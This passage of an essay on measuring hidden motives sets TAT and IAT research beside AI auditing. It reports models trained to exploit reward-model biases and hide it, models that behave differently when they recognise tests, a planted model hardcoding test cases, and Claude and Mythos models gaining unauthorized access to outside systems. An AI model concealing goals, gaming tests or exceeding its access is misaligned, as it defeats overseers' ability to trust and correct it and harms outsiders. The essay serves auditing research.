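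Some of the support for the theory came from a 1955 experiment by deCharms and colleagues. Story scores predicted how well people solved anagrams, and the value people said they placed on achievement predicted which traits they ascribed to another person. Neither measure predicted the other outcome. However, reviewers have listed anagrams among the structured tasks that questionnaires should predict better. The theory needs a clear rule for sorting tasks, since otherwise its supporters can classify a task after seeing the result.

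As with the IAT, a low correlation with self-report could just reflect a poor test, so the theory's predictions about behavior matter more. Spangler examined them in a 1992 meta-analysis of 105 studies of achievement:

| Measure | Correlation with outcomes such as income and job success | Correlation with outcomes such as school performance |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | .22 | .19 |
| Questionnaires | .13 | .15 |

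In these averages, stories predicted both kinds of outcome slightly better than questionnaires did, and even a correlation of .22 amounts to only 57% correct placements. Schultheiss and Brunstein say that Spangler confirmed the theory, with stories predicting only the first kind of outcome and questionnaires only the second, but the averages don't show that.

Stories did predict behavior more strongly when the task itself offered an incentive, as the theory predicted, but the matching prediction about questionnaires and social incentives failed. Spangler also didn't control for intelligence, which is related to both story scores and income. His results are fairly good evidence that stories contain some information about achievement, but much weaker evidence that people have two separate achievement motives.

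### Stories that disagree with one another

In 1972 Doris Entwisle objected that the test was too inconsistent to predict anything. The score for one story poorly predicts the score for the next, and the test's internal consistency (alpha) rarely exceeded .30 to .40. Her conclusion was too strong, because a measure with a reliability of .35 can still correlate up to √.35 = .59 with a perfectly measured outcome. The low alpha still needed an explanation, especially since total scores are fairly stable over time. *The reliability of a Picture Story Exercise measure of implicit motives* (Schultheiss, Liening and Schad, 2008) cites average retest correlations of .60 after a week, .52 after a month and .37 after a year.

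Atkinson replied that writing about achievement satisfies the need for a while, so a strong story tends to precede a weak one. If so, a person whose scores rise and fall should be easier to measure, because the test captures several cycles. Reuman tested this in 1982 with 61 male students. Among men whose story scores varied a lot, those scores correlated .62 with the number of arithmetic problems they attempted, compared with .20 among the others. If the groups were about equal in size, this is borderline evidence of a real difference. A much larger study in 2002 found no sign that writing about a motive in one story affected the next.

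A better explanation, from Schultheiss and colleagues, is that different pictures engage different people. One person may associate achievement with a laboratory and another with a trapeze act. The researchers had 90 students write about the same eight pictures twice, two weeks apart. Alpha for the three motives ranged from −.02 to .43, while total scores correlated .37 to .61 between sittings. Each student's pattern of high and low scores across the pictures also tended to recur, with average correlations of .21 to .40.

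Some arithmetic shows how a test can be inconsistent and stable at once. Suppose a general tendency to write about achievement accounts for 6.3% of the variation in the score for a single story, a lasting reaction to that particular picture accounts for 36%, and the rest is noise. With eight pictures, alpha is

8 × .063 / (1 + 7 × .063) = .35

while the total scores from two sittings correlate

(8 × .063 + .36) / (1 + 7 × .063) = .60

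Alpha treats the reactions to particular pictures as noise, but they recur at the second sitting and so raise the retest correlation.

Gruber and Kreuzpointner (2013), in *Measuring the Reliability of Picture Story Exercises like the TAT*, instead blame the way researchers calculate alpha. They say the problem disappears if researchers treat the scoring categories, rather than the pictures, as the test's items. But alpha would then measure whether different themes agree within a set of stories, and a tester looking for a motive needs to know whether people respond similarly in different situations.

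If Schultheiss and colleagues are right, a total score mostly measures how many of the pictured situations engage a person. The same person might score quite differently with eight other pictures, just as one of Hartshorne and May's pupils might cheat in class but behave honestly at a party.

### Training a goal into a model

In AI research, a model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues made one with the hidden objective of exploiting the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training.

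Marks and colleagues trained the model in two stages, according to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). They first trained it on artificial documents about 52 supposed biases, including a liking for movie recommendations, unnecessary decimal places and chocolate in recipes. They then used example answers and reinforcement learning to make the model exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. They left some biases out of this second stage.

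The omitted biases provide a check on whether the model learned an objective or a collection of separate habits. Separate habits would give it no reason to exploit biases that it had only read about, whereas an objective of giving reward models whatever they score highly would lead it to exploit those too. In the replication, the second stage made the model exploit the five omitted biases more often, although the researchers had removed every example in which those biases applied.

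This is good evidence that the model learned something more general than a list of habits, but it may have learned only to do whatever the documents described. A researcher could check by telling the model that reward models now dislike chocolate in recipes. If the model is trying to please reward models, it should stop adding chocolate.

The objective also gives the model a reason to hide it. According to the documents, reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behavior. In the replication, the researchers trained the model further not to make such admissions, and its confession rate fell almost to zero.

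### People and agents as auditors

Marks and colleagues then held an auditing game, in which four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of the teams found it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) say in *The Model Organism Lottery* that teams found it by examining features from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. Three successes in four attempts are consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The same teams can't repeat the game to narrow this range, because they now know the model's objective.

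An AI agent can start afresh each time. In 2025 Anthropic had an agent play the game. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. It succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early guesses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. The data search and the interpretability tools were key to success, and an outside auditor may have neither. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so these rates may not hold for other models.

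The December 2025 replication used a different base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a simpler training method instead of reinforcement learning. Asking the original model to write the user's next message had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to continue a description of an AI assistant had done so in 11.4%. Both rates were close to zero in the replication.

The replication did find an internal feature that became active when the model exploited a bias. But the researchers already knew the model's objective, and the feature also responded to chemistry terms. They acknowledge that they don't know whether finding the feature would have helped an auditing team.

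### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors across the 56 AuditBench models, rather than a single objective. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others are harder to find. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally, and another subtly favors Russia's interests when discussing policy. The investigating agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools.

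The agent could always hold an ordinary conversation with the model. These are its success rates with some of the additional tools:

| Additional tool | Runs in which one of ten guesses was right |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Helper model writes openings for the model to continue as raw text | 58.0% |
| Helper model sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Helper model writes the beginnings of the model's answers | 51.6% |
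| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all "black-box", which means they use only the model's inputs and outputs. "White-box" tools, which read or alter the model's internal activity, helped on some models but never matched the best black-box tools overall.

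The helper model made a large difference because the agent rarely used the techniques well by itself. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never tried it. When it could write the beginning of the audited model's answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

Some of the other tools misled the agent. The alteration meant to make models honest often made them claim faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these. With others, the agent had good evidence but didn't follow up on it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The interpretability tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

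The ranking therefore measures both how much information each tool provided and how well this agent used it. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help.

How the models were trained mattered as much as which tool the agent used. The easiest models to audit had learned their behavior from documents, and the researchers had trained them not to confess by showing them only good answers. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs with these models. The hardest models had learned from example conversations, and the researchers had also shown them confessions as answers to avoid. The agent succeeded on 22.2% of runs with these, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

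All 56 models had a planted behavior, so these rates also don't show how often the agent would accuse a model that had none.

### From planted behaviors to natural ones

The most successful tools may work partly by recovering training material. Raw text completion found the behavior in more than 80% of runs on models trained with documents, which are also raw text. In Sheshadri and colleagues' announcement of AuditBench, the model that favored Anthropic's researchers revealed this bias by writing user messages such as "I'm working at Anthropic on AI safety." Its training conversations had included such users. A goal that developed during ordinary training might have no documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it.

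White-box tools may also have an unrealistic advantage. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 model organisms with that of the models they came from. The differences clearly revealed the subject of the extra training, and the researchers concluded that these traces were stronger than realistic training would leave. They recommended mixing as much unrelated material as possible into the training data.

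Szablewski and colleagues tested whether more realistic training makes behaviors harder to find. They used three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk with seven training methods, adjusting the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often with every method. In the most realistic method, they worked the quirk into one stage of the model's original training. They also trained "student" models on the answers of models that already had a quirk.

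One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. An investigator using it identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models the researchers had trained directly, but only 10.8% of the time in those made with the most realistic method. The rate was 16.3% for students and 5.6% for students of models trained on pairs of better and worse answers. So a quirk can be much harder to find in some models even when the behavior is just as strong.

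Mixing in unrelated material was a less reliable way to make the test harder. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, it substantially lowered success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The models were also very small, with about a billion parameters, and none had a quirk that gave it a reason to hide that quirk. The results show that success on one kind of model organism doesn't carry over to others, but we can't use them to estimate the success rate for a large model with a goal of its own.

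More natural models aren't always harder to read, though. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that training can damage a model. They studied 80 models that followed a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. The original training had taught the models to answer only "yes" or "no", and one of them gave no reasons even when asked. Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a gentler method, which preserved more of their general abilities.

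They then tried nine tools on both versions. One was the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words. With this tool, the models whose abilities improved most also tended to become easier to audit. Similarly, across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, success with the logit lens had a correlation of .76 with general knowledge.

Crude training can bias a test in either direction. It may leave obvious traces that make a behavior too easy to find, or damage the model so that its answers and internal activity contain less evidence of the behavior. An auditor can't correct for both by assuming her tool will do a fixed amount worse on real models.

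### Lies that nobody requested

Lie detectors provide a more direct comparison between artificial and natural cases. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports on detectors that use the internal activity of two Llama models. Overall the detectors scored well, with AUCs of .94 and .98, but the test data combined lies the researchers had prompted with lies the models told without an added instruction. The detectors separated the prompted lies from truthful answers almost perfectly. At the threshold the researchers used in practice, they caught only 9% of the spontaneous lies in the smaller model and 2% in the larger one.

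An auditor who validated such a detector on prompted lies would badly misjudge its performance on the other kind. The gap does not necessarily mean that the two kinds of lie have different motives, because the detector may have learned the wrong thing.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains how this can happen. If a researcher trains a detector only on two-answer questions that the model is supposed to answer truthfully, the true answer and the expected answer are always the same, so the training examples don't determine which one the detector learns to track. When the model is supposed to lie, the two answers are opposites. A detector that tracks the expected answer might then have an AUC of .62 for the expected answer and .38 for truth, which is worse than guessing. The model may still represent the truth internally, even though the detector's low score for truth suggests otherwise.

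The same paper urges caution about claiming a general difference between models that learned to deceive because training rewarded it and models told to deceive. The researchers saw an apparent difference in one family of models, but it did not recur in other families when they compared pairs of models that behaved alike. So the evidence that detectors often fail on new kinds of deception is stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation of why they fail.

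Auditing agents have found at least one behavior that nobody planted. Anthropic's agent found that Claude 4 tends to enter what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. Methods developed on planted behaviors can therefore find natural ones, but how often they do so is unknown because nobody knows how many behaviors the agent missed. A conspicuous habit is also easier to notice than a goal a model conceals.

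### Hiding a goal and being unaware of it

A model trained to deny a behavior doesn't necessarily know that it has the behavior. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Some may have learned the denial as a reflex. The labeling problem thus arises again even when researchers planted the behavior themselves, because knowing what they trained a model to do isn't enough to know what it believes.

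A model might also be unable to report a natural goal. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has a bad goal but isn't aware enough of it to report it, even when answering honestly. Because models describe their learned behaviors unreliably, *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains an add-on to make them report those behaviors more often, but it leaves open whether the resulting reports come from introspection.

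A tool's success rate can depend on what share of the models are hiding a goal rather than unaware of it. Suppose a confession tool finds the goal in 70% of models that are hiding one and in none of those that are unaware. On a benchmark where 90% of the models are hiding their goal, the tool would succeed 63% of the time. If only 20% of models with goals from ordinary training were hiding them, it would succeed 14% of the time. An auditor doesn't know which kind of model ordinary training will produce, so she should report results for the two kinds separately.

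### Choosing better test cases

Suppose an auditor wants to detect whether a model is motivated to pass automatic checks by any means. She could plant this motive in models using several training methods, develop her test on models made with some of those methods, and save the rest for the final trial. If the test detects the motive in 80% of the models made with the methods used in development and 30% of the others, the lower figure is a better guide to how well the test will work on an ordinary model, although it may still be too high.

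She also needs copies trained on the same amount of harmless material. If the test flags those too, it is detecting the extra training, not the motive.

She could also use McClelland and Atkinson's method, which has the advantage that it can be applied to the model she wants to audit. In half of the runs, she could tell the model that a failed check will end the project, then see whether the test score is higher in those runs. But a higher score would show only that the test responds to a temporary pressure. The lie detectors that worked on prompted lies are a reason not to assume that the test would also respond to a lasting motive.

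The remaining option is to compare models whose misconduct nobody planted, such as Mythos 5, with better-behaved ones, such as Opus 5.5. Someone who didn't know how the two had behaved in AISI's hacking challenges could run the auditor's test on both and predict which one had attacked outsiders. A correct prediction for one pair would be weak evidence, since a guess is right half the time. Guessing would get at least nine of ten pairs right only about 1% of the time.

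## Allowing for respondents that recognize the test

A test that distinguishes Mythos 5 from a better-behaved model this year may fail next year if models learn to recognize it. Psychologists faced the same risk with people, and built indirect measures partly to keep respondents from deliberately controlling their scores.

### Faking a timed test

The IAT is harder to fake than a questionnaire, but people can fake it. The woman in the earlier scoring example averaged 700 milliseconds on one pairing and 850 on the other, for a D of 0.50. If she deliberately slowed down by 150 milliseconds on the easier pairing, her averages would be equal and her D would be 0.

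Few people work out how to fake an IAT without help. *The Effect of Implicitly Incentivized Faking on Explicit and Implicit Measures*, a study of athletes' attitudes to doping, suggests that faking an IAT is almost impossible the first time someone takes it, easier with practice, and easier still with a good strategy. In *Exaggeration is Harder Than Understatement, but Practice Makes Perfect!*, people took a self-esteem IAT honestly, faked it in their own way, then faked it twice more after researchers had recommended a strategy. They were better at lowering their scores than at raising them. *IAT faking indices revisited* suggests that this is because people without a strategy tended to raise their scores by speeding up on the pairing they already found easy, where they had little time left to save.

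Coaching matters most when people use the test to make a decision about an individual. Researchers have adapted the IAT to judge which of two accounts of someone's past is true. *The autobiographical IAT*, a review of this work, describes an experiment by Verschuere and colleagues in which people committed a mock crime and then tried to appear innocent. Many succeeded on their first attempt, but only if the researchers had taught them to slow down.

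In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers told people to fake their responses, so the results show what people can do, but not how many would do it for their own reasons.

*Lying on the Dissection Table* (Röhner, Thoss and Schütz, 2022) cites a study in which experts examined records of people's responses and did no better than chance at identifying who had faked. Röhner and her colleagues trained statistical classifiers on seven datasets from 1,039 people. Depending on the conditions, the classifiers' success ranged from chance to 100%, and they were better at detecting faked low scores than faked high ones.

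Some signs of faking mainly identify people who failed at it. In the work on faking indices, people trying to lower their scores often made extra errors, but those who made more errors weren't significantly more successful. A tester who discards everyone with this sign may lose some usable scores and keep the well-faked ones. The classifiers were also trained on people who were told to fake, so they may do worse on people who decide to fake on their own. Lie detectors trained on requested lies similarly missed most spontaneous ones.

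### Noticing the picture

The affect misattribution procedure seemed to avoid this problem, because warning people about the pictures did not change the results. But in 2023 Hughes and colleagues found that the effect was larger when people said the picture had influenced their answer than when they said it hadn't. This doesn't prove that noticing the influence produces the effect, because someone who calls a symbol pleasant after seeing a puppy may notice the match afterward and conclude that the puppy influenced her. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the procedure works only because people don't notice the picture's influence.

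*The Affect Misattribution Procedure Revisited* proposes that people turn the task into a yes-or-no question about whether the symbol is pleasant, and treat the picture as a hint. In three experiments, slightly changing the answer options canceled the pictures' effect once and reversed it twice. If a change of wording can reverse the scores, they can't directly measure how much people like the pictures.

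### Why one faker matters more than the average

Questionnaires are the easiest to fake, since a job applicant only has to work out which answer looks best. Röhner and colleagues cite a study by Birkeland and colleagues that found more faking on conscientiousness than on extraversion in self-reports, as we'd expect from people who want to look like reliable workers. This is a concern for integrity tests, which ask about similar qualities.

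If every applicant exaggerated their honesty by the same amount, an employer could still rank them correctly. She would go wrong only if she judged them against norms from volunteers who had nothing to gain, because the applicants would all look unusually honest.

The harder problem is that some people exaggerate more than others. Suppose honest scores follow a normal distribution, and a random tenth of applicants raise theirs by one standard deviation. The average rises by only 0.1 standard deviations, and the test's correlation with later conduct falls from .30 to about .29, a change a researcher would hardly notice. But if the employer hires the top-scoring tenth, about a third of those hired will be fakers.

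This is one reason a test can keep its predictive validity for a group while becoming unfair or useless for individuals. An auditor is usually in the employer's position because she has to decide about one model, which may be the one that fakes.

### How often models recognize tests

In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model had an AUC of .83 overall and .95 for transcripts of agents using tools; guessing would give .50.

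*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, including some from tests that companies currently use before releasing a model. The AUCs ranged from .76 to .89. For each of the three companies whose models are closed to outsiders, the newest model did best. The scores aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones because the transcripts differ.

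These figures depend on how the researchers asked. For two sets of work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never said that the task was meant to measure its performance. Yet when asked where the same transcripts came from, it identified them as tests more than 89% of the time. Both answers may be sensible, since a test can consist of realistic work. The results also depend on which model wrote the transcripts. Every judge model in Li and colleagues' study found conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use, so a careless choice of transcripts can change which model seems best at spotting tests.

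A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so developers also look for recognition during the test itself. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Sonnet 5 model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a blog post by cheema (2026), gives later figures from Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 system card (the safety report published with a model). An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped one of its choices.

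| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The blogger objects that the card gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Readers need to know this to decide how far to discount the audit. Developers have already lost some evidence because of test recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

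Recognizing the test is part of a wider difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Whether recognition changes conduct

Recognizing a test can make a model behave better. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make the model less likely to mention being tested. In some cases it then took more misaligned actions in scenarios designed to tempt it.

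Recognition can also make a model behave worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks the request will have no real consequences. The largest comparison, *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, used 32,170 runs. Telling Claude Opus 4.7 in its instructions that safety researchers would review its response made it about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests. The same message made Qwen3 235B 22 points more likely to refuse, so an auditor can't apply the same correction to every model.

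But that message may also have convinced Opus 4.7 that safety researchers had a legitimate reason to ask. The change would then reflect who was asking, not whether the model thought it was being watched. A second message saying that safety researchers need the answer for their daily work would help separate these explanations.

In the runs behind this comparison, neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning, so an auditor who searched the reasoning for the word "test" would have missed the effect. Studies that edit models' reasoning differ on how much thoughts about being tested matter. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two of them. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing such thoughts changed how often models took covert actions, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.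 The two studies used different models and measured different outcomes, so both may be right.

Researchers can also look for recognition in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using this activity in all six models studied, with AUCs above .70. But the prompts also differ in wording, which affects a model's activity, so the classifier may have detected the wording even if the model did not recognize the test.

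### Tests that become training material

People who take an IAT have rarely read the research on it, but a language model may have been trained on the published test, the scoring rules, other models' answers and articles criticizing the results. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* notes that much of what users ask models probably appeared in some form in their training data.

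Knowing about a test can change a model's behavior on it even if the model hasn't seen the exact questions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that models may behave more safely after learning about evaluations in training, even if they never mention being tested. If that safer behavior doesn't extend to real use, publishing a description of a test could raise later models' scores without making the models safer.

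Developers create a second problem when they use a test to choose between versions of a model, because the winning score tends to exaggerate how much better the chosen version is. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, and half of the variation in their scores reflects real differences while the rest is noise. The best-scoring version will be about 1.87 standard deviations better than average. On a fresh set of equally good questions, we'd expect it to still be better than average, but by only about 0.93 standard deviations.

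Training a model directly on the test is worse, because the developer keeps any change that improves the score, whether it weakens the motive or affects only the answers. The score can't distinguish between these cases, so a developer who wants to use a test in training should hold back a substantially different one to check the result.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the concern the model raised most often in welfare interviews was whether its own reports were valid. It often noted that it might give positive answers only because of its training. The concern is reasonable, but raising it isn't good evidence of self-knowledge, since the model could have learned to raise it from training too.

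### Remedies

One remedy is to make tests resemble real use, but details such as believable names and dates may not be enough. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the surrounding scenario was realistic. An auditor should therefore start with work that people ask for and change it only as much as needed to create an opportunity for misconduct.

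She could begin with records of real conversations and have the audited model write the later replies. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, but the results still depended on which company's model had written the original. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models. Complete realism also carries a risk, because a test with real internet access can hurt real people, as in AISI's July 2026 incident.

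Unpublished questions make it harder for a model to rely on memorized answers. *Grounding Generative Evaluations* proposes having language models write new questions from documents such as a textbook, which makes used questions easy to replace. But no document can supply the correct answer about a model's motive, as a textbook can for questions about its subject. A model may also recognize new questions if they follow a familiar design. Once the auditor has run the questions on a developer's computers, she needs an assurance that the developer won't add them to its training data. Secrecy also prevents other researchers from finding her mistakes, so she could publish each set of questions after she stops using it.

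The auditor can also compare behavior with and without signs of testing, much as the bogus pipeline compared people's answers with and without the machine. The simple difference may be far too small, because the model can recognize some tests without obvious signs. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of runs when it recognizes a test and 10% when it doesn't. If it recognizes 80% of the tests with signs and 60% of those without, the two rates of misconduct will be

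- with signs: .80 × 1% + .20 × 10% = 2.8%
- without signs: .60 × 1% + .40 × 10% = 4.6%

Removing the signs raised misconduct by 1.8 percentage points and lowered recognition by 20. If recognition fell another 60 points, to zero, misconduct should rise by three times as much, or 5.4 points, from 4.6% to 10%. This calculation gives the true figure, but only if the signs affect behavior solely through recognition and the auditor knows the recognition rates. An auditor who asks the model for those rates has to assume that it answers honestly, which Li and colleagues say nobody has tested.

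An auditor with access to the model's internal activity can try to suppress its recognition of the test directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift* describes a study by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activity during tests so that it acted as it did with real users. They could check the result because they had planted the difference. With an ordinary model, more misconduct after the adjustment could mean that the auditor has removed its caution or damaged its judgment, so she should also make unrelated changes of the same size and see whether those increase misconduct too.

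### When the model does not know its motive

A model that doesn't know its own motive can't deliberately conceal it, just as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers couldn't have hidden the effect of a stocking's position. But recognizing the test can still distort the result. The shoppers might have chosen differently if they had known that psychologists were watching, and a model may become more careful whenever a task looks like a test, even if it doesn't know which tendency is being tested. Realistic tasks therefore remain useful, as do comparisons of the model's behavior with and without signs of testing.

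Training on the test also does as much damage as it would if the model knew its motive.

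## Turning a score into a verdict about one model

An audit has to end in a decision, such as whether to release the model. If a test flags a model, the chance that the model has the motive depends on the test's accuracy and on the base rate, which is how common the motive is among similar models.

### Rare conditions and imperfect tests

Meehl and Rosen (1955) raised this problem in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, written for clinical psychologists, who were using test scores to diagnose patients. They argued that a test is efficient only if it produces more correct decisions than going by the base rate alone. If 90% of a clinic's patients don't have a condition, a clinician who never diagnoses it is right 90% of the time, so relying on a test that is right 85% of the time would lead to more mistakes. Meehl and Rosen found it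 difficult or impossible to tell whether most published tests met this standard.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applies similar reasoning to the screening of US government employees. The Council imagined giving a polygraph test to 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees who pass |
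|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Set to avoid false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

With the first setting, only about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. With the stricter setting it is about one in 20, but eight of the ten spies pass. The stricter setting classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, fewer than the 99.9% that calling everybody loyal would get right.

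The National Research Council assumed an AUC of .90. If the scores of spies and loyal employees follow normal distributions with equal spread, such a test would flag about 1,660 loyal employees when set to catch eight spies, and about 40 when set to catch two, so the Council's figures are sound. They are also generous to the polygraph, because the median AUC in the laboratory data the Council reviewed was .86. A test with that AUC would flag about 2,500 loyal employees when set to catch eight spies. The laboratory studies mostly asked people about a specific mock crime, and the Council thought accuracy was almost certainly lower in screening, where the questions are vaguer.

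The Council concluded that if agencies use the polygraph for screening at all, a failed test should do no more than trigger a detailed investigation. Doctors also screen people with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for those who screen positive, and no such test exists for the polygraph. The Council accepted that polygraphs may deter spies or prompt confessions because people believe they work, which is also how the bogus pipeline worked. But officials who share that belief may relax their other precautions.

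### The same arithmetic for AI models

Suppose a test flags 80% of models that have a hidden motive and 10% of those that don't, and that 1% of models have the motive. Among 10,000 models, the test would flag 80 of the 100 with the motive and 990 of the other 9,900. A flagged model therefore has about a 7.5% chance (80/1,070) of having the motive. For a model that passes, the chance is about 0.2% (20/8,930).

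This test is right 89.9% of the time. It fails Meehl and Rosen's standard because calling every model harmless would be right 99% of the time. But that comparison counts all mistakes equally. If the auditor delays every flagged model, she prevents 80 bad releases but also causes 990 needless delays. That is worthwhile if a bad release does more than about 12 times as much harm as a delay.

A second test can help a great deal if it makes its errors independently of the first. Before any testing, the odds that a model has the motive are 1 to 99. A positive result is eight times as likely from a model with the motive as from one without it (80% against 10%), so it changes the odds to 8 to 99. A positive result from a second, equally accurate test changes them to 64 to 99, a chance of about 39%. A third such result would raise the chance to about 84%.

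If the second test shares all the first one's errors, it will flag every model the first one flagged, and the chance stays at 7.5%. Most pairs of tests will fall in between, especially if they share a procedure or an AI judge. For example, the second test might flag 90% of the models the first one flagged correctly and 50% of those it flagged wrongly. A second positive result would then be only 1.8 times as likely from a model with the motive as from one without it, and the chance would rise to about 13%.

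### Where a base rate could come from

The 1% in this example is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Share of models with the motive | Chance after a positive result | Chance after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |

A developer could estimate the share of models with hidden motives from its earlier models. But even if it had examined 20 of them with a perfect test and found no hidden motive, the true share could plausibly be as high as 14%. In practice, the test isn't perfect, the 20 models have much of their training in common, and the next model's training will differ from theirs.

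Another possible source is a search for misconduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. The scan had missed some transcripts, which turned out to contain a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial scan for signs of internet access to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

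If Claude had wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the transcripts it reviewed, it would have raised about 9,200 false alarms. People can identify such false alarms by checking the records to see whether a model got into an outside system. This is the accurate follow-up test that the polygraph lacks, but it works only for conduct. The four incidents don't provide a base rate for any motive. The testers had told Claude in each one that it was in a simulation without internet access, so a model could have broken in without meaning to harm anyone. A model with a harmful motive might also never have had an occasion to act on it.

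Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that when a company reports good results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training just taught its models to game the benchmarks. Without a trusted way to detect a motive to undermine human control in any model, nobody can count how many models have it.

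The test's error rates are uncertain too. In AuditBench, the investigating agent succeeded less than half as often on the hardest group of models as on the easiest. If a test caught only 22% of models with the motive and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, a pass would lower the chance that a model has the motive from 1% to 0.9%. An auditor should therefore report how much her result changes the odds, and show the resulting chance for several base rates and detection rates. If the decision is the same across the plausible range, she doesn't need to choose one figure.

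She should also consider why she is testing this model. Harmful motives are probably more common among models that have already attacked outsiders, as Mythos 5 did, than among models in general. But if she uses the attack to choose a higher base rate, she can't count it again as a test result.

### What the number on the scale means

Some tests give a score rather than a yes or a no, and someone has to decide what counts as high. In 2006, Blanton and Jaccard, in *Arbitrary Metrics in Psychology*, called a scale arbitrary if nobody knows where a given score places a person on the thing being measured, or how much of a change one point represents. This is a separate problem from reliability and validity. They illustrated it with a measure of height on which something scores 8,400. The measure is perfectly accurate, but the number means nothing until one learns that a newborn scores 8,060, a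 father 8,240 and a one-story house 8,800. (The formula is to add 200 to the height in feet and multiply by 40, so 8,400 is ten feet.)

Their main example was the IAT. Milliseconds are a meaningful measure of time, but nobody knows how much preference a gap of 150 milliseconds represents. A score of zero doesn't necessarily mean no preference either, because the pleasant words might be more extreme than the unpleasant ones, or the pictures of one group might be more typical than those of the other. Converting scores to percentiles doesn't help, since it shows only how someone compares with other people.

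Blanton and Jaccard proposed tying scores to events. To check a scale meant to measure preference between two CDs, a tester can let people take one home. People who score zero should choose each CD about half the time. For the race IAT, the tester would look for the score at which people treat Black and White people equally. But people can restrain themselves, so someone with a real preference might still treat everyone equally.

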